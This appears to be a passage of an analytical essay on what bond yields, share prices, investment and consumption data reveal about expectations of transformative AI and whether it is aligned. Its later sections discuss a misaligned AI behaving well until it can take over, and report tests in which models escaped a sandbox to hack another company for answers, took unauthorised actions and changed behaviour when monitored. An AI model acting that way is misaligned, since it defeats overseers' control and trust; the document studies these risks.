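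Bond yields fall around the 17 good-news releases, and leaving out any single date makes little difference. One of those dates is 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier, which could have moved yields for reasons unrelated to AI. If Andrews and Farboodi leave out two or three dates, yields still fall, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant.

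Other checks are more reassuring. Yields fell around good-news releases in each of the three periods examined separately (2022–23, 2024 and 2025). At long maturities, the fall remains significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. It also stands out against random dates drawn only from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

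Share prices fit this explanation less well. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, whose chips several of the laboratories use, moved unusually around the releases, apart from brief periods early in the window. If the releases contained enough news about AI to move government bond yields, one might expect Nvidia's shares to react too. Changes in expected profits and in the rate at which investors discount them could have cancelled out, but that would be another coincidence.

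### What changed between versions

The first draft, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered only 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported an average fall in yields of more than 0.12 points. It estimated a change in beliefs equivalent to 0.132 points on the real rate per release, but used the wrong sample. The September 2025 version corrected this estimate to 0.208. The current figure of 0.098 is based on longer-dated TIPS, while the earlier ones came from ordinary Treasuries with maturities of up to ten years, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the effect has shrunk.

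Some release dates also changed. The 2025 versions dated OpenAI's o1 model to its full release in December 2024, but the latest version uses its September preview. It also moves xAI's Grok 1.5 from 28 March to 15 May 2024. Either date is defensible for each model, but the choice determines which weeks of bond trading count as a reaction to AI.

In the September 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi had expected bond yields to move unusually far around AI model releases, sometimes up and sometimes down. The moves were of ordinary size, but a disproportionate number were downward. That is a strange pattern for important news, though a steady series of small surprises in one direction could produce it.

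In 2025 they thought investors had probably lowered their expectations of growth or of extreme outcomes. In 2026 they conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and that yields alone cannot show what investors expect from it. They define transformative AI as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, which is a looser definition than most growth models use.

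### Open and closed models

All the flagship models in the main sample are closed, meaning only the company that made them can run or modify them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeats the exercise with 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, including models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The table shows the change in 30-year yields from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, compared with the general trend.

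| | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries | down 0.13 to 0.18 points | up 0.11 to 0.15 points | 0.27 to 0.30 points |
| TIPS | down 0.07 to 0.10 points | up 0.07 to 0.09 points | 0.15 to 0.18 points |

When Björkegren combines all 47 releases, the effect is close to zero. If this is right, AI releases as a whole may not have changed investors' beliefs about growth or extinction much, and the large totals from adding up closed releases are misleading.

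The difference between open and closed releases is more reliable than the rise in yields around open ones, which in some tests can't be distinguished from the ordinary trend. Yields moved in much the same way whether a model scored high or low, and whether an open model was Chinese or not. The difference is therefore not explained by open models usually being less capable than the best closed ones, or by many of them coming from China.

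Björkegren also finds no clear difference in how yields moved between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. Mixing open and closed models could hide such a difference. Among closed releases alone, yields fell more when forecasts moved earlier, but the estimate is extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fall around good-news releases, but the result is less statistically significant.

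One possible explanation is that an open model lets thousands of ordinary firms build their own AI systems, and they may borrow to do so, whereas large technology companies can pay for more of their spending themselves. Investors might also expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or consider them more dangerous because users can remove the safeguards. Either belief would raise yields in the standard equation. Björkegren does not choose among these explanations and acknowledges that the release dates may coincide with unrelated market movements.

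### Evidence from 2026

Both samples end in 2025, so neither includes the models released in 2026. The closest update is an analysis by the asset manager PIMCO, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished on 6 July. PIMCO counts 43 days since January 2023 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek released an important model, but does not say when the last of these was. It tracks the real rate that investors can lock in today for a five-year loan starting in five years. This rate fell by about one percentage point in total on the 43 release days. It rose by about one point over the whole period, so it rose by about two points on the other days combined.

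PIMCO uses only the release days, which avoids overlapping windows but misses any leaks and delayed reactions. The fall averages about 0.023 points per release day. PIMCO does not report a test of whether the fall could be due to chance. If the rate typically moves by 0.06 points a day, the total over 43 random days would usually be within 0.4 points of zero, and a fall of one point would happen by chance about once in 200 tries.

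PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields reflects a smaller term premium, the extra return on long-term bonds. If so, only about half of the fall could come from changes in expected interest rates, and so from changed beliefs about growth or extinction.

The two-point rise on other days could also be partly due to AI. Companies announce data centres, borrow to build them and report profits on days without a model release, and such news may well push yields up. AI could therefore have raised real interest rates since 2023 even if yields fell on release days.

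## Which indicators could separate an aligned from a misaligned AI economy

Bond yields are one of several economic indicators that might move as transformative AI approaches. Most of these indicators can show at best that such AI is coming, not whether it is aligned. Aligned and misaligned AI could build the same machines and raise output just as fast, and expected growth can raise interest rates as much as expected extinction does.

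An indicator separates an aligned from a misaligned AI economy only if it is more likely to move in one than in the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the coming AI is misaligned. If an investment boom is 90% likely either way, seeing one leaves the estimate at 20%. An observation that is 90% likely with a misaligned AI but 30% likely with an aligned one raises the estimate to 43%.

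Before a takeover, figures for output, investment and spending describe what people and companies are doing now, and only prices reflect beliefs about what a future AI will do. After a takeover, the indicators differ more between an aligned and a misaligned economy, but people can no longer reverse the takeover.

| Indicator | Before a takeover, with either kind of AI | After an aligned takeover | After a misaligned takeover |
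|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Rise or fall with expected growth; fall if investors expect extinction | High if people still own the companies | Worthless to people |
| Capital spending | Rises | Very high | Very high |
| Output per hour worked | Rises | Rises without limit as hours shrink | Rises without limit as hours shrink |
| Labour's share of income | Falls | Near zero, but people have other income | Near zero |
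| Human consumption relative to output | Falls while investment booms | A smaller share of far larger output | Falls to zero, at once or after decades |
| Household saving | Falls if people expect riches or extinction; rises if they fear for their wages | Probably high, because machines earn so much | Disappears along with human income |

### Capital spending

Capital spending has changed the most so far. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year.

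Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate the growth that would justify such spending. In their model, a company buys AI equipment until the last purchase only just pays for itself, so the amount it wants rises in proportion to how productive AI is. The same four companies and Oracle spent $155 billion in 2022, enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion if AI equipment lasts about four years. Between 2024 and 2027 the five companies will have spent about $2.45 trillion, including an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027. After replacing worn-out equipment, this spending brings the stock to about $1.67 trillion, or 2.7 times its old size, so the companies are acting as if AI had become 2.7 times as productive.

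A jump of that size would add about 5% to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another such jump in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | What AI adds to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

On average, AI adds about 26% to GDP by 2030. But the spending data support only the first row. The other two rows come from the 50% probability, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. For the years after 2030, they use share prices to estimate a 4% yearly chance of further jumps. Growth then averages about 7% a year once AI makes up most of the economy, but the range is very wide. If two jumps occur by 2030, for example, AI adds between 58% and 440% to GDP by 2050 in the middle 80% of their simulations.

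The companies could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter recall the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which telecoms companies built for customers who never came. AI investment in 2026 is about 2.4% of American GDP, including some spending outside the United States, compared with a peak of about 1.5% in that boom. Each company may also be investing in the expectation of winning a market that they cannot all win. But even if each expects to be the only survivor, its spending implies a jump in productivity, from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle.

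We can learn almost nothing about alignment from capital spending. In the model, AI equipment has to earn 40% a year, 25% to cover wear and 15% for investors. The model leaves out extinction, but adding an extinction hazard of 1% a year to its formula would raise the required return to 41% and reduce the amount of equipment companies want by less than 4%. That change would be too small to detect in spending that is roughly doubling in a year.

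### Productivity and the labour share

Wachter and Wachter conclude that the boom shows up in investment data but not yet in productivity data. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous twelve years but no faster than the average since 1947.

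A modest AI boom would be hard to see in these figures. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030 if there are no further jumps. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recently revised its growth rate for a single quarter by 0.7 points, so it would take several years of data to distinguish such a boom from noise.

A growth explosion would be obvious, but output per hour would soon stop being a useful measure. If output rises by 20% in a year and hours worked fall by 10%, output per hour rises by a third. As hours approach zero, output per hour rises without limit, whether or not people receive any of the output.

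The labour share looks more like what the automation models predict. Workers received 53.0% of US nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. But the decline started well before today's AI. The share was generally between 60% and 66% for much of the postwar period and still above 64% in 2001, according to Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* (2026). Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently.

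Some of the income share that workers have lost has gone to replacing worn-out equipment, not to profit. Texas Border Business cites an estimate that this replacement takes nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income. Computers wear out quickly, so an investment boom in them can lower the labour share even if AI replaces no workers.

Under full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero whatever the AI's goals are, so it can help distinguish an aligned economy from a misaligned one only when combined with data on who receives the rest.

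### Consumption and saving

Human consumption would differ most between an aligned and a misaligned economy, because a misaligned AI could raise output while people got nothing. The saving figures in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, August 2026* (2026) imply that American households were spending about $23 trillion a year. That is roughly 70% of GDP, the same share Kulveit and colleagues gave in early 2025.

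A fall in consumption's share of output would not prove that AI was misaligned, because an aligned growth explosion also needs enormous investment. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation, households come to save 56% of output. If an economy that consumed 80% of its output cut that share to 44% overnight and then grew by 18% a year, consumption would stay below its old level for more than three years. People would look worse off during that time, even if the boom later made them rich.

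A consumption share that kept shrinking for decades would be more worrying. People invest in order to consume later, so investment can explain a large drop but not a decline that never ends. People can keep getting richer throughout such a decline, so the consumption share could be a better warning than living standards.

Consumption statistics would still miss some kinds of misalignment. Clean air and a survivable climate, for example, have no market price, so consumption figures would not show an AI degrading them.

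Household saving is even harder to interpret. Libnanews' *United States* reports that households saved 4.1% of disposable income in both August and October. In October, real disposable income rose by 0.5% but real spending fell slightly. People might be saving little because they expect to be richer, because they expect to die soon, or because prices have risen by 3.8% in a year and left them with less to save. People who fear for their wages save more, and in Maresca's model, where people race to own capital, they start by saving about 80% of output. Because models of transformative AI can produce such different saving rates, the saving rate cannot show that transformative AI is coming, let alone whether it will be aligned.

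### Share prices and bond yields read together

Bond yields alone cannot distinguish expectations of faster growth from fear of extinction, but share prices might help. In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin pointed out that extinction risk lowers share prices, whereas faster growth may or may not raise them.

In the standard equation, expected growth equals the real bond yield minus a share's dividend yield (its yearly dividend divided by its price). An extinction hazard raises both yields by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. The table assumes a 1% discount rate and no uncertainty about growth.

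| What investors expect | θ | Real bond yield | Dividend yield | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 1 | 3% | 1% | 2 points |
| 4% growth | 1 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| 2% growth and a 2% yearly hazard | 1 | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| 2% growth | 2 | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| 4% growth | 2 | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2% growth and a 4% yearly hazard | 2 | 9% | 7% | 2 points |

Shares are risky, so investors demand an equity premium, and the gap between the real bond yield and the dividend yield equals expected growth minus this premium. In May 2026 the S&P 500 had a dividend yield of 1.06%. Wachter and Wachter compare this with a 30-year real yield of 2.7%, which makes the gap 1.6 points. They add an assumed premium of 5 points to get long-run growth of about 7%. With a premium of 3 points, the same prices would imply growth of 4.6%. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends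 per share grow faster than total dividends, so economic growth could be lower still.

AI could also change the equity premium. In one of Wachter and Wachter's calculations, with a risk aversion of 3, the chance of further jumps raises expected consumption growth by almost four percentage points. The safe rate rises by only half a point because growth also becomes more uncertain. The equity premium rises by about three points. The gap between the yields would widen by only half a point, even though investors expected much faster growth.

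The level of share prices puts a rough limit on the lasting extinction risk that investors expect. If θ is at least 1 and growth is certain, the dividend yield cannot be lower than the yearly extinction hazard. At a dividend yield of 1.06%, shareholders as a group could not expect a permanent hazard much above 1% a year, although buybacks loosen this limit. A one-off extinction risk could still go unnoticed, because a 10% chance that everyone dies next year would lower share prices by about 10%, no more than an ordinary market correction.

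The same reasoning helps with the AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, around which real yields fell while the S&P 500 mostly moved as usual. One possible explanation is that the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 percentage points. If that fall were permanent, share prices should have risen by about 10% per release at a dividend yield of 1.06%, and by 7% at a yield of 1.5%. A lasting drop in the fear of extinction is therefore unlikely to explain the lower yields. But if the hazard fell only for 10 to 20 years ahead, the period the bond calculation covers, share prices would have risen by less than 1%, which is too little to detect.

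Andrews and Farboodi also found that the extra yield on corporate bonds over Treasuries rose around disappointing AI releases, perhaps because investors think AI progress helps companies repay their debts. But neither kind of bond pays after extinction, so the gap between their yields, like the gap between Treasury and TIPS yields, reflects only futures in which money still matters.

### The limits of prices

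No asset pays its owner after human extinction, so economists can't use insurance prices to learn how likely investors think extinction is, as they can for a house fire. They have to infer it from the prices of other assets, and an error in the assumed discount rate, equity premium or θ causes an error in the estimated risk.

Prices also cannot reflect misalignment that nobody knows about. A misaligned AI may behave well until it has control, because good behaviour wins it more trust, customers and computing power. During that time it would earn the same profits as an aligned AI, so investors would have no reason to value its owners' shares differently. A long record of good service would reassure them, even though a patient misaligned AI would have the same record.

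Prices may become harder to interpret if AI systems do most of the trading. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, supports part of this concern. People can learn from a price only if they know roughly how other traders turn information into trades. If bond yields rise after the release of an AI model, an analyst can work out why human investors might have sold. If the sellers were AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, the price may still reflect the information, but people cannot extract it. Human traders would also be less willing to bet against price movements they could not explain, which would make markets more erratic.

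Brunnermeier calls this problem asymmetric understanding, because AI systems learn from human writing how people think, while people cannot follow how the systems think. He presents it as an extreme scenario to prepare for and expects AI's benefits for finance to outweigh the dangers. He offers no evidence that the scenario describes today's markets.

Brunnermeier also does not argue that prices would stop reflecting human beliefs about survival. Whether they would depends on whose money the AI systems trade. If they manage money for people, a danger to those people should still raise interest rates, and the AI systems might judge the danger better than human traders do. If they trade for themselves, money keeps its value for them after people are gone. The hazard m would disappear from the interest-rate equation, and bond yields would no longer rise as human extinction became more likely.

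### Forecasts of growth and extinction

Forecasters can answer questions about growth and extinction directly, so researchers don't need to infer their beliefs from prices. The Metaculus forecasts that Andrews and Farboodi use are about when general AI will arrive, not what it will do. A forecasting site could ask the same people about growth, extinction, and each combination of the two.

Asking forecasters how likely extinction is if growth explodes can distinguish views that separate questions about growth and extinction cannot. Suppose forecasters see a 40% chance of a growth explosion by 2050 and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction can only follow a growth explosion, the risk of extinction given an explosion is 25%. If the two are unrelated, the risk is 10%. The answers to the separate questions are the same in both cases.

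Asking forecasters the same questions around each AI release could also help to explain bond yields. If yields fell mainly when forecasters became less worried about extinction, rather than when they lowered their growth forecasts, fear of extinction would be a more likely cause than expected growth. This works only if the two forecasts sometimes move separately. If every impressive model raises both, even 30 releases will not be enough to tell their effects apart.

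Forecasters have the same problem as investors, since nobody scores a forecast after extinction. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 20% therefore gets the best score by answering 0%. A forecasting site could instead score people on how well they predict other forecasters' later answers, but this rewards agreement as well as accuracy. It could also ask about disasters that most people would survive, such as one that kills 1% of the world's population, and treat the answers as a rough guide to the risk of larger ones.

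### Economic data and direct tests of AI

Some forms of misalignment are visible only in the economy as a whole. Every AI system could pass its tests and do what its owner wants while the systems together shift income, land and decisions away from people. Statistics on consumption and ownership could reveal this shift while people still had time to respond. In the earlier example of AI systems that own themselves, their share of all capital would pass a tenth after about 28 years, when people would still own about nine tenths. Statistical agencies would have to count AI-owned capital separately to notice this.

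Economic data are also hard to falsify because many companies and agencies collect them independently. An AI that diverted large amounts of energy, land or metal would leave traces in the data, at least as long as people still checked them. And growth indicators can help people decide when to spend more on safety, even if they provide no evidence about alignment.

Economic indicators would not expose a misaligned AI that cooperates until it can take over. If an aligned and a misaligned AI have acted identically in every situation so far, they have produced identical economic data. Telling them apart requires testing them in new situations or examining how they work internally.

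Brunnermeier describes two tests from 2026 that revealed behaviour no economic statistic would have shown. In July, OpenAI reported that its models had exploited an unknown software flaw during a test of their hacking skills. The models gained internet access that the test was meant to block, then broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to look for the test's answers. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. American productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% that quarter, a figure that would not have revealed either problem.

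Tests can also mislead, because a model that passes may act differently in use. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they saw signs of monitoring. But even an unreliable test can be informative. Suppose it catches half of all misaligned AIs and wrongly fails 5% of aligned ones. Someone who starts with a 20% estimate of the chance of misalignment should lower it to 12% if the AI passes and raise it to 71% if it fails. None of the economic indicators could justify a change that large before a sudden takeover.
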